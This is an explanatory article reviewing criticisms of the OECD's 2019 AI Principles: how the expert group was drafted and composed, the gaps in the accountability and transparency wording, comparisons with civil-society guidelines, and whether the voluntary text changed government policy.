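# Criticisms of the OECD AI Group of Experts and the 2019 AI Principles

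## How the principles were drafted and who sat on the expert group, 2018 to May 2019

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements about artificial intelligence, five on how organisations should build and use it and five on what governments should do about it. They form the core of the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation"), a legal text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income countries. All 36 members at the time accepted the text, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first common standard for AI that governments had agreed on. In June 2019 the G20 countries, including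 China and Russia, agreed on non-binding principles derived from the OECD's (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, 2019).

Critics have complained that companies had too large a part in the drafting and most of the world had none, and that the principles are vague about who is responsible for harm, cannot be enforced, and barely address the risk of catastrophe. Some of the evidence they cite concerns other documents, such as technology companies' ethics codes or the guidelines that a European Commission group wrote in the same months. Those documents had different authors, and their faults are not evidence of faults in the OECD principles. The complaints about companies and absent countries depend on how the principles were drafted.

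### The legal form and the path to adoption

The OECD's member governments make decisions in its Council, and committees of government delegates prepare the texts. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, was responsible for AI. Its delegates come from member and partner countries, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).

A Decision of the OECD Council binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but according to the explanatory note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it carries "great moral force", and governments that accept one are expected to do their utmost to carry it out. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain.

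The OECD had held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group that would "scope" principles, with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. Scoping meant proposing what the principles should cover and what the main terms should mean; the legal drafting stayed with governments. The group became known as AIGO, the AI Group of Experts at the OECD. (Since 2022 a standing working party of governments has used the same abbreviation. It is a different body.)

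AIGO met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2019. The summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* announced the Dubai session as the group's last. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired both AIGO and its parent committee. Two subgroups worked on the definition of AI and the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

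After Dubai, governments took over the drafting. The committee wrote a draft from AIGO's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019, only about a month after the experts finished. Ministers adopted it in Council on 22 May, a year after the committee's first decision.

The first five principles concern "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. The other five concern governments. In the wording of 2019 they come to this:

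- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: stakeholders should steer AI towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
- 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
- 1.3 Transparency and explainability: AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and enable those whom an outcome harms to challenge it.
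- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should function properly throughout their lifecycle without "unreasonable safety risk", and AI actors should manage risks at every phase.
- 1.5 Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles, according to role and context.
- 2.1 Research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment.
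- 2.2 A digital ecosystem for AI: governments should foster infrastructure and ways of sharing data and knowledge.
- 2.3 An enabling policy environment: governments should adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition, and consider controlled settings for trying out AI systems.
- 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market: governments should equip people with skills and take steps towards a fair transition for workers.
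- 2.5 International co-operation: governments should work together on the principles, on technical standards and on comparable measurements.

### How much say companies had

Marc Rotenberg, a member of AIGO, headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group. He held one of the two seats for CSISAC, the committee that represents civil society at the OECD. While AIGO was still at work, Rotenberg (2018), in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, warned an OECD strategy meeting that a country should not base its AI policy only on the views of officials and companies. He was discussing national strategies and made no accusation against AIGO. The broader charge that Western states and corporations dominate the making of AI rules appears in Okolo and Raji (2026), *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, among other places. Readers can test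 part of that charge, as it applies to the OECD text, against the OECD's published list of participants.

The list names 55 members. The table sorts them by the delegation each person is listed under. "Company-linked" means that the person's listed employer was a company or a company's laboratory, or that the person represented BIAC, the business committee at the OECD.

| Delegation | Members | Company-linked |
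|---|---|---|
| National governments | 31 | 0 |
| European Commission | 2 | 0 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 | 4 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 | 0 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 | 0 |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | 0 |
| Invited experts | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 9 |

Some of these people could go in more than one column. Six of the 31 on government delegations worked at universities or research institutes, such as Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, who sat for Japan, but they are counted with the governments that sent them. The five company-linked invited experts came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Element AI, Telekom Innovation Laboratories Israel and Cosmo Tech. Michel Morvan of Cosmo Tech also presided over a French research institute. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and announced its profit-making arm only in March 2019, after AIGO's last meeting. Without Morvan and the OpenAI expert, the company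 total falls to seven.

Of the four members from BIAC, the business committee, Barry O'Brien worked for IBM and Carolyn Nguyen for Microsoft. The OECD listed Ludovic Peran and Norberto Andrade with job titles in public policy and privacy but no employer, an awkward gap in a document meant to show who took part.

People linked to companies held nine of the 55 seats, or 16 per cent, so the claim that companies had most of the seats is wrong. They were, however, the largest bloc among the 22 members from outside governments and the Commission. Civil society had four of the 22, counting two invited experts from advocacy groups as well as the two from CSISAC, and the unions had two, so business people outnumbered both together by nine to six. Including the 17 further contributors whom the OECD thanks at the end of the list changes little, since only one of them is listed as working for a company,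 in IBM's research arm.

Company staff did not hold the group's leadership posts either. Besides the Korean chair, the group had four subgroup co-moderators: a Mexican telecommunications regulator, a Slovenian researcher, an official of the US National Science Foundation and a research director at the French institute INRIA.

Seat counts are only a rough measure of influence. They don't show who attended, who wrote the first drafts, whose technical knowledge the others relied on, or who was lobbied in national capitals. A policy director from OpenAI may well have had more influence on a discussion of machine learning than a trade official did. At least nine of the 31 government delegates came from ministries or agencies for industry, enterprise, commerce or the economy, including both Australians and the delegates of Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. Germany sent someone from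 its labour ministry. No delegate's listed employer was a data protection authority or a justice ministry. Business interests could therefore also have influenced the text through government delegates, not only through BIAC's four seats.

The wording offers some support for this reading. In the preamble, governments refer to preserving "economic incentives to innovate" and to making trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But the first phrase also appears in the official history as part of the committee's own aim for the Recommendation, and an organisation for economic co-operation hardly needs companies to suggest it. The same reasoning would also imply that the two union members were influential, because Principle 1.2 includes "internationally recognised labour rights" and 2.4 includes a fair transition for workers through "social dialogue", the usual term for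 talks between employers and unions.

### From the experts' paper to the governments' text

Comparing AIGO's proposal with the adopted Recommendation would provide better evidence. The OECD published the experts' work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, whose abstract gives most prominence to a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for its lifecycle. The abstract also reports the Recommendation's adoption on 22 May, so at least this version of the paper came out after that.

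One difference is in the definition of an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes the experts' explanation that a system works by "utilising machine and/or human-based inputs/data", and their definition of a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of the system's environment. The adopted definition omits both. It describes a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy. The description of the lifecycle still uses the word "models" but does not explain it.

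Leaving inputs out of the definition looks more like an attempt to shorten it for a legal text than a favour to anyone. The omission still had a drawback, and the governments put inputs back in 2023, as the current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records. Sun and colleagues trace most later regulatory definitions to OECD texts and find the line between a model and a system still unclear. That matters where a law gives model makers different duties from system makers.

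The official history contains no list of amendments to the ten principles themselves. The OECD says the committee wrote its draft by "drawing on" the experts' final document. The OECD's *About AIGO* says the experts' proposal "formed the basis" for the principles. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, from the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two AIGO members worked, describes proposals that the OECD reviewed and developed. These accounts are consistent with either light editing or heavy rewriting.

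No documented case is known of a company altering a clause of the OECD text, whether in AIGO or in the committee. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it would be if successive drafts had been published, but those who claim it happened bear the burden of proof. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's separate expert group, called that group's guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society* (2019) and said that no non-negotiable red lines were left in them. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* adds a participant's claim that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, had the term "red lines" removed. She declined to comment on the claim.

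The OECD's reply is that the process was "participatory in nature", with input from a broad range of sources, and that AIGO brought together government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia. The membership list bears this out. Civil society and the unions were in the group from which the proposal came, and their place at the OECD was an established one: Rotenberg recalled that business and unions had belonged to its structure from the outset and that civil society had gained formal recognition in 2008. He used his speech to present the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a civil society coalition had published a month earlier, and to press for a ban on the general scoring of citizens by governments. (What civil society made of the finished text is a separate matter.)

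Inviting representatives to take part, however, is different from consulting the public. In the same speech, Rotenberg praised the United States for taking formal public comments on its AI research plan. The official history of the OECD text mentions no similar request for public comments.

### Who was not there

The reply is much weaker on geography. Twenty of the 36 member countries had delegates in AIGO, as did three non-members: Russia (two), Singapore (one) and the United Arab Emirates (one). The other 16 members, including Italy and Spain, had none. China, India and the African governments had none either. Mexico was the only Latin American country in the group, since Chile, also an OECD member, had no delegate.

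Six non-members accepted the Recommendation in May 2019, but none of them had a delegate among the 55 experts who worked out the proposal. The three non-members that did have delegates did not accept it then. The six may have had some say later, in the committee, since partner countries take part there. Five of them were Latin American, and the only delegate from that region was Mexico's, who represented Mexico alone. Romania, the sixth, was somewhat better placed because Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia had delegates.

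Okolo and Raji object to this order of events. They argue that frameworks such as the OECD's gain momentum without most countries of the Global Majority, their term for the socioeconomically marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They say these countries should have a significant part in starting agreements, not just be allowed to sign them "after they have been drafted". The membership list supports the complaint in AIGO's case.

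Defenders of the OECD point to its openness. Any government may adhere to the Recommendation, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the OECD among bodies that restrict membership by economic status but are relatively open to like-minded outsiders on AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits the organisation's "global reach and multi-stakeholder approach" with helping widely accepted practices to develop. Its co-author Olivia Erdélyi helped to make the principles as New Zealand's delegate in AIGO, so this is a participant's defence, though it rests on the OECD's record of standards since 1961.

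Non-members of the OECD can adhere to the principles, but few governments from the missing regions have. Eight non-members had adhered by December 2023, according to the OECD's implementation report as published by the Austrian Federal Chancellery. Egypt was the only African country among them, and Singapore was the only one of AIGO's three outside participants.

Speed is the better argument for limiting the negotiation to a small group of governments. UNESCO, with 194 member states, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, two years after the OECD. A wider group might not have agreed on anything by May 2019. That would justify a small negotiation among governments, but it does not explain why an advisory group with room for 13 invited experts listed no one from an African or Chinese institution. The OECD says it takes regional representation into account for the network of experts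 that succeeded AIGO in 2020.

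## First criticisms of the wording, May and June 2019

Roger Clarke (2019), a Canberra consultant and visiting professor of cyberspace law and computer science, published an item-by-item assessment of the five principles for AI actors on 26 May 2019, four days after ministers adopted the Recommendation. He gave the principles 20 points out of 50 and called the result "highly inadequate".

### Clarke's 50 principles

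Clarke had developed the standard for comparison before the OECD text came out. In *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*, Clarke (2019) describes starting with a set of themes postulated from earlier reading on ethics and the threats that AI poses. Clarke then collected 30 sets of principles by other bodies, 22 on AI and eight on the ethics of information technology more generally. Merging these produced 50 principles under ten themes. The principles were short instructions such as "Justify objectives" or "Avoid deception of humans". Clarke gave a document one point for each principle that it reflected at least modestly.

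The highest score so far was 37, for the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group had published in April 2019. Clarke matched the OECD text to 20 principles and found the other 30 "entirely missing". The gaps were far from evenly spread:

| Subject of the theme | Principles | Found in the OECD text | Example of a missing principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing impacts | 9 | 2 | Consult the people affected and let them take part in design |
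| Complementing people | 2 | 1 | Do not replace people unless the system is demonstrably more capable |
| Human control | 7 | 3 | Ensure human control over autonomous behaviour |
| Safety and well-being | 6 | 3 | Do not manipulate vulnerable people |
| Fairness and rights | 6 | 3 | Protect freedom of expression and association |
| Transparency | 3 | 3 | None |
| Quality of data and results | 9 | 2 | Test whether results are valid |
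| Security and resilience | 4 | 2 | Recover promptly from incidents |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | Make the responsible organisation easy to identify |
| Complaints and redress in practice | 2 | 0 | Ensure that appeals and redress work |

The OECD did well on transparency but badly on routine checks before a system is built and while it runs. Impact assessment and the quality of data and results account for 14 of the 30 omissions.

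Clarke concluded that the text would strengthen companies and agencies wanting to use AI "without due care", and the governments willing to let them. The assessment gives no evidence for this, and there could hardly have been any four days after adoption. Clarke also judged the text more favourably in light of the OECD's history. The organisation had always put economic development first, and the United States, which Clarke considered an outlier on responsible corporate behaviour, had always been strong in its negotiations. Clarke therefore saw some value in 20 reasonably well-worded principles with an American signature, but still expected the OECD to lose its lead to the European Union, as it had in data protection. The OECD's 1980 guidelines had once led that field, but Clarke considered the 2013 revision a failure.

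### The qualifying phrases

The wording often fell short even where Clarke awarded a point. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should "commit to" transparency and responsible disclosure. Clarke objected that an organisation can commit to something and never deliver it. The objection is fair for that sentence, but the next sentence is a direct instruction that AI actors "should provide meaningful information". The text is also non-binding, and "should" already weakens the requirement, so "commit to" weakens it very little further.

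Clarke had a better case against Principle 1.2, under which AI actors should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". Under Clarke's own list, a person should review decisions before anyone acts on them. Under the OECD wording, such a review need only be possible, so a company could install an override button, never use it, and still conform. The words "such as" weaken the clause further by making human determination only an example of a safeguard that an organisation might choose.

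The third phrase, "consistent with the state of art", matters most because it appears in all five principles except 1.1. Clarke read it as excusing organisations from explaining a decision when the technology cannot produce an explanation. The phrase could also mean the opposite, that organisations must keep up with the best methods available. On that reading, a lender would have to choose a model it could explain over an equally accurate opaque one. The Recommendation does not settle which reading is right. In *Principles for Responsible AI*, Clarke (2020) rejected the excuse outright for machine learning, arguing that designers cannot set aside requirements that older systems already met "merely because they're difficult to comply with".

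### How much the score is worth

The OECD's score of 20 out of 50 is better than it looks, because the 50 principles were merged from 30 documents and almost any single document falls well short of them. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) gives scores for the 22 earlier AI documents, and only the Commission group's final guidelines and its draft, which scored 29, beat the OECD. The European Parliament's 2016 recommendations on robotics scored 16 and the Universal Guidelines for AI scored 14. Google and IBM scored seven each, and Microsoft and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics scored five each.

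The comparison with the Commission group is also lopsided. Its guidelines were among the 30 sources, so ideas found only there could enter the list and later earn the guidelines points. The OECD text came too late to be a source. Length also skews the comparison, because Clarke drew on about 15 pages of the Commission group's guidelines, while the OECD's five principles fill about one page. Every match that Clarke cites for the OECD comes from those five principles. The OECD's five recommendations to governments earned no points, although recommendation 2.1 deals with representative datasets and Clarke listed data quality as missing.

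Weighting all 50 principles equally causes further problems. Two of them call, in nearly the same words, for protecting data against improper access, alteration or deletion, and the OECD text earned both points with the same clauses. Clarke counted a duty to comply with human rights law as present but freedom of expression as missing, though human rights law normally includes freedom of expression. A weak match earned as many points as a strong one. The list has no separate item for the general scoring of citizens by governments, so a document that banned it outright would gain no points for the ban.

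Clarke described a set of principles as "no more than a checklist", and the assessment is most useful when read that way. The total depends on how Clarke divided up the subject. Regardless of those divisions, readers can confirm that the OECD text includes no duty to consult the people affected or to make the responsible organisation easy to identify.

### Who answers under Principle 1.5

The last of the five principles, on accountability, was a single sentence in 2019: "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for ..." Governments expanded it in 2024.

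The sentence leaves out most of what people usually mean by accountability. The term "AI actors" may cover a data supplier, a developer, a reseller and a user organisation at once, and 1.5 has no rule for choosing among them. It does not identify whom they must answer to, and it contains no complaints procedure or remedy. Clarke gave the OECD a point for remedies, based on 1.5 and two clauses elsewhere about challenging outcomes and tracing decisions, but added that it was "far from clear" that these included an effective way of correcting errors.

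For example, suppose a software firm builds a system for judging credit applications, and a bank follows the system's recommendation to turn an applicant down. Both companies are AI actors, because one designed the system and the other operates it.

On paper, Principle 1.3 means that the applicant should find out that an AI system was involved and be able to understand the outcome. Because the outcome was adverse, the applicant should also receive "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it, so as to be able to challenge it. If the system marked the applicant down for a missed payment, the applicant should learn this and could reply that the payment was someone else's.

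Principle 1.3 puts the duty to supply information on AI actors in general, which leaves unclear whether the bank or the software firm must inform the applicant. The bank knows the applicant but may have received only a score from the software. The software firm knows how the model works but has no dealings with the applicant, and it may treat the model as a trade secret. If nobody can explain the model well, both companies can appeal to the state of the art. The applicant also needs somewhere to take the challenge, such as the bank's complaints desk, a financial regulator or a court. Principle 1.3 mentions none of these, sets no deadline and does not require a person to look at the application again.

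Suppose the challenge reveals that the firm trained its model on old records from a time when lenders turned away most people in the applicant's district, and that the model learned to do the same. Under Principle 1.5, each company answers according to its role. The firm can argue that the bank should have tested the model on its own customers, and the bank can argue that it bought a finished product. Principle 1.4 would help an investigator, because AI actors should keep datasets and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, but it does not settle the companies' dispute. Even if they settled it themselves, nothing in the five principles would entitle the applicant to a new decision, a corrected record or compensation.

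One reply draws on the Recommendation's preamble, where governments noted that existing law on human rights, consumer protection and personal data already applied to AI in some respects. The OECD also describes the text as a complement to its older standards, meant to be flexible enough to last. On this view, the applicant's remedy comes from national law on credit, discrimination and data protection. The reply is reasonable on courts and compensation, since forty-two countries with different legal systems could not be expected to agree on an appeals procedure in a page of principles.

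It is a poor answer to the question of who is responsible, because naming the responsible organisation requires no court and very little text. The Universal Guidelines for AI had done so in one sentence seven months earlier. The Commission group's guidelines of April 2019 also required that the entity accountable for a decision be identifiable, as did a framework that the government of Australia, an OECD member, proposed that month. With such a clause, the applicant in the loan case would at least have known whom to approach first.

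### The Universal Guidelines and EPIC's request

The Universal Guidelines were civil society's main alternative. Public Voice, a coalition run as a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), issued them in Brussels on 23 October 2018, between AIGO's first and second meetings. By May 2019 more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed them. EPIC (2018) reported that Rotenberg, its head and an AIGO member, had urged OECD governments to endorse them too, arguing that the public "must be given the opportunity to participate" in making AI policy.

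On 31 May 2019, EPIC filed comments with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that had asked for the public's views on AI standards. EPIC urged the United States to start implementing the OECD principles and, according to EPIC's notice of the filing (2019), to "go further" by also adopting the Universal Guidelines. The guidelines go further beyond the principles on some points than on others.

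The OECD text and The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) differ only narrowly on access to the logic of a decision. The guidelines give every individual the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". The OECD text also covers factors and logic, but only for people harmed by the outcome. It leaves out techniques and adds qualifications about context and the state of the art that the guidelines do not have. The Public Voice's *Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) accepts that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but insists that an explanation must still be possible.

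The difference is larger on assessment before deployment. The guidelines allow an institution to deploy a system only after adequately evaluating the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and the memorandum adds that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead. The OECD's Principle 1.4 calls for continuous risk management in every phase of the lifecycle, including design and testing, which come before deployment. But under that principle an organisation could manage and document a serious risk and still launch, whereas an assessment under the guidelines may rule out deployment.

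The OECD text has no equivalent to the guidelines' ban on general scoring, which forbids national governments from keeping a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents. The drafters argued that a single number carries a judgement from one part of a person's life into all the others. They also argued that a private score might at least face competition and regulation, while nothing would counterbalance a government's. The OECD principles do include privacy, dignity and non-discrimination, and a critic of a scoring scheme could cite all three. But the government running the scheme could answer that it respected them, a defence that a flat ban rules out.

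Two more of the guidelines' clauses go beyond the OECD text. One forbids secret profiling systems. Principle 1.3 comes close, since it says AI actors should make people aware of their interactions with AI, but a person can be profiled without interacting with an AI system. The other clause obliges an institution to shut down a system that humans can no longer control. The closest equivalent in the 2019 OECD text was a remark in the definition of the lifecycle that the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point", which describes an option operators have but does not require them to use it.

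The guidelines are not stricter in every respect. The memorandum qualifies their right to "a final determination made by a person", acknowledging that nobody can insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car. In such cases it asks for a human assessment after a failure. The guidelines are also no more enforceable than the OECD principles, and they lacked the formal acceptance of 42 governments that the OECD had just obtained.

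### Praise from the same critics

EPIC welcomed the principles but considered them incomplete. Its *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), published on the day of adoption, credited civil society groups with "a key role" in developing the principles, and CSISAC's *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) carried the same text. EPIC's notice also recalled Rotenberg's earlier call for democratic countries to set "red lines for certain AI applications".

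EPIC's praise calls for some caution, because EPIC had helped to set up the civil society committee at the OECD, its president had worked on the proposal, and it had strong reason to present the result as a success. Its preference for the Universal Guidelines calls for the same caution, since they were its own project. Still, EPIC kept its position after the launch. EPIC (2020) reported that in February 2020 Rotenberg praised the OECD's work at the opening of the OECD's AI policy observatory in Paris and warned about automated decisions in employment, education and criminal justice.

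That September, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) asked a US commission on AI and national security to treat the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines as "a baseline for AI regulation". By then EPIC wanted Congress to pass binding rules for federal agencies. The obligations it chose included access to the factors and logic behind a decision, disclosure of the responsible institution, evaluation before deployment, and bans on secret profiling and general scoring. All of these came from the Universal Guidelines, while the OECD principles supplied the agreement among governments.

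Amnesty International took a similar view in June 2019, in an article that criticised companies rather than the OECD. It condemned "ethics-washing", the use of ethical principles to improve a company's image and avoid regulation. Google's AI principles, for example, had not stopped the company's work on Dragonfly, a search engine for China, and Amnesty thought that protests by employees and human rights groups had done more to deter it. Amnesty also described how some technology companies had helped to draft the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on machine learning and equality, and then declined to endorse it. One company representative explained that people would use it to hold the companies accountable.

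Amnesty criticized company codes for lacking enforcement and independent oversight. It called the new initiatives from the OECD and the UN human rights office "a welcome international arrival" and hoped they would bring states together around robust governance, because self-regulation by companies "clearly isn't working". The OECD principles also lacked enforcement and independent oversight, but Amnesty was counting on governments to supply them.

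## Whether a voluntary text changed government policy, from 2019 on

Amnesty was relying on governments that had promised very little. The OECD calls a Recommendation a "political commitment", and a government that ignores one faces no penalty. The text includes no procedure for complaints against governments that have formally accepted it, and no outside body audits what those governments do.

The only formal check is a report on implementation, which the OECD Council in 2019 instructed its digital policy committee to produce within five years. Government delegates make up the committee, so the adherents are largely reviewing themselves. Under the current text, the next report is due by May 2029, and after that the committee has to report only every ten years.

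Even with an enforcer, the principles would be hard to enforce because their wording is loose. Under recommendation 2.1 governments "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research, so a government that considers it and decides against it has complied. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, make a similar objection to the G20's version of the principles. They say that all G20 members support fairness in AI, but the EU's idea of fairness involves banning facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability. The example overstates the EU's position, since its AI Act bans only some uses of facial recognition. It also applies less well to the OECD's own principles, because China has accepted only the G20 text and the OECD's adherents are a more like-minded group.

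Even so, the adherents have taken different approaches to regulating AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) describes a comprehensive AI statute in South Korea, a Japanese act without penalties for companies, and a British system that relies on existing regulators for each sector. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and in January 2025 it revoked the executive order that had directed federal work on AI safety and civil rights. It had accepted the OECD principles before that order was issued, and revoking the order did not require it to abandon them. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, says it is unclear whether the OECD's urging will be enough to stop national approaches from diverging.

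Defenders of soft law, meaning rules that states agree to but no court enforces, usually argue that it can keep up with technology. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* cites the OECD principles as a prominent example of such flexible rules. The record supports the argument. In 2023 the OECD Council adopted a new definition of an AI system 23 days after the committee had approved it. By contrast, Roberts and colleagues point out that states have historically been slow to ratify Council of Europe conventions.

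The OECD also says that its voluntary standards work. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) attributed their "high level of implementation" to evidence, consensus, toolkits and periodic reviews. That claim covers most of the roughly 270 instruments it has in force, and it may be true of many of them but not of the AI Principles. Consensus does not guarantee action. All of UNESCO's members adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools, and the others suffered no consequences.

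### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) of the Oxford Internet Institute made a more general argument against relying on principles. The paper began with a finding, which the OECD had endorsed, that many of the 84 or more AI ethics statements had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance gave false comfort, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

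One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients share an aim, which is for the patient to be well. Doctors also have a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders, so public and private interests compete.

Doctors also inherit professional norms, which the profession has revised after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Software engineering has no general licensing, and its professional codes are short and theoretical.

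Medicine has proven methods for applying its principles too. Ethics committees and professional boards work through difficult cases, and clinicians mostly follow the resulting policies and precedents rather than the principles themselves. AI developers have no tested equivalent. "Fairness" has several conflicting meanings, and widespread agreement on the word doesn't justify any one of them, so developers have to defend each step from the word to a design requirement. The remaining difference is that medical bodies can identify and punish negligence, while AI development has no comparably strong legal or professional mechanisms for accountability.

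Mittelstadt's argument applies well to the five principles for AI actors, since a company trying to follow them will face all four problems. It applies less well to the five recommendations to governments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the OECD (2024) version of the text as applying primarily to government. Governments are supposed to serve the public, and Mittelstadt accepts that a commitment to public service may be implicit in the institutions that use AI in the public sector. Governments can also pass laws and set up regulators, and they answer to courts and voters at home. However, nobody holds them to their promise to the OECD, and they have no better method than developers for turning "human-centred values" into a workable rule.

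Mittelstadt also wrote that the approach based on principles "could be deemed successful" if a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and data subjects emerged from AI ethics. This is a fairer test for the OECD text than whether engineers consult it.

### The precedent of the privacy guidelines

Defenders of the principles can point to an earlier voluntary OECD text that seems to have changed government policy. In 1980 the OECD issued privacy guidelines, which its *AI Risk & Accountability* describes as the first internationally agreed privacy principles. Over the following decades, many countries passed privacy laws.

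Clarke, who gave the AI principles a low score, included a short history of data protection that says three European instruments "drive developments worldwide": the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the EU's 1995 directive and the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. All three bind the states they cover. The directive also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so a country whose companies handled European data had a commercial reason to pass a privacy law. The OECD guidelines created no such pressure.

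The influence of the guidelines is hard to separate from that of Convention 108, which followed only a year later and left the voluntary text little time to operate alone. The OECD may well have supplied ideas that European legislators then made compulsory. If so, the precedent is only partly encouraging for the AI principles, because they too would need a binding law from elsewhere to put them into effect.

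### What the OECD counted

In spring 2024, the Council received the report it had asked for. In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the text and that it was still "fit for purpose overall". Of the 46 adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three were developing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD's policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them.

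These figures come from the governments themselves. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each jurisdiction to report new policies in a structured survey, with details such as the budget and the target group. An entry is good evidence that a policy exists, but not that it worked. Some entries are not national policies. In May 2026, for example, a contact point added UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics to the database, now called the OECD's *Policy Navigator* (2026).

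Even an accurate count could not show that the principles caused the policies. That would require knowing what governments would have done without the principles, and many were already working on AI policy. Canada, China and Finland published AI strategies in 2017, two years before the Recommendation, and China has never adhered to it. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave governments another reason to write AI policies.

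If the 70 jurisdictions in the database include all the adherents and the EU, those 47 reported an average of about 18 initiatives, compared with about seven for the other 23. But most adherents are rich countries with large civil services, which would probably have more AI policies even without the Principles, and more staff to report them.

Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine accepted the Recommendation after May 2019, so researchers could test its effect by comparing how policy changed in those countries and in similar countries that did not accept it. The study would be small, but it would be better evidence about causes than the total of 1,020.

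The OECD's examples are also more useful than its totals. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in their national strategies. Denmark and Ireland included them in public-sector guidelines, and Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data. In its risk management framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency to which EPIC had sent its comments, used a later OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. These governments and agencies evidently found the OECD's work useful, but nearly all the documents they used it in are also voluntary.

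### What the adherents reported

To supplement the database, the OECD sent a questionnaire in December 2023 to government delegates on its AI working party. Most reported positive outcomes from adhering to the principles, and a few were neutral. They valued the principles as guidance for new policies and as a common basis for working with other countries.

Some adherents reported that their main difficulty was translating the values-based principles into "practical, actionable measures", because the principles are so general. Limited technical knowledge and money made this harder. Mittelstadt had identified the same lack of a method for putting principles into practice in AI development. The officials who reported the problem had no obvious motive to exaggerate it, since a failure to implement the text reflects badly on them too.

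Several adherents also thought that the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks and that regulation was needed too. Some suggested that the OECD set up mechanisms, with benchmarks, for monitoring and reporting on implementation. Critics of the voluntary approach ask for much the same. The principles can still be "fit for purpose" if their purpose is to guide governments, but these answers give little support to the view that guidance is enough.

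The complaint about practicality may, however, have come from only a few governments. The OECD summarised the replies about implementation with words such as "some" and "several", so readers cannot tell whether three governments complained or twenty. Only 17 respondents answered the question about the greatest opportunities from generative AI, and only seven answered the one about the greatest risks. The OECD nonetheless wrote that "most Adherents" regarded disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, based on what could be as few as four answers.

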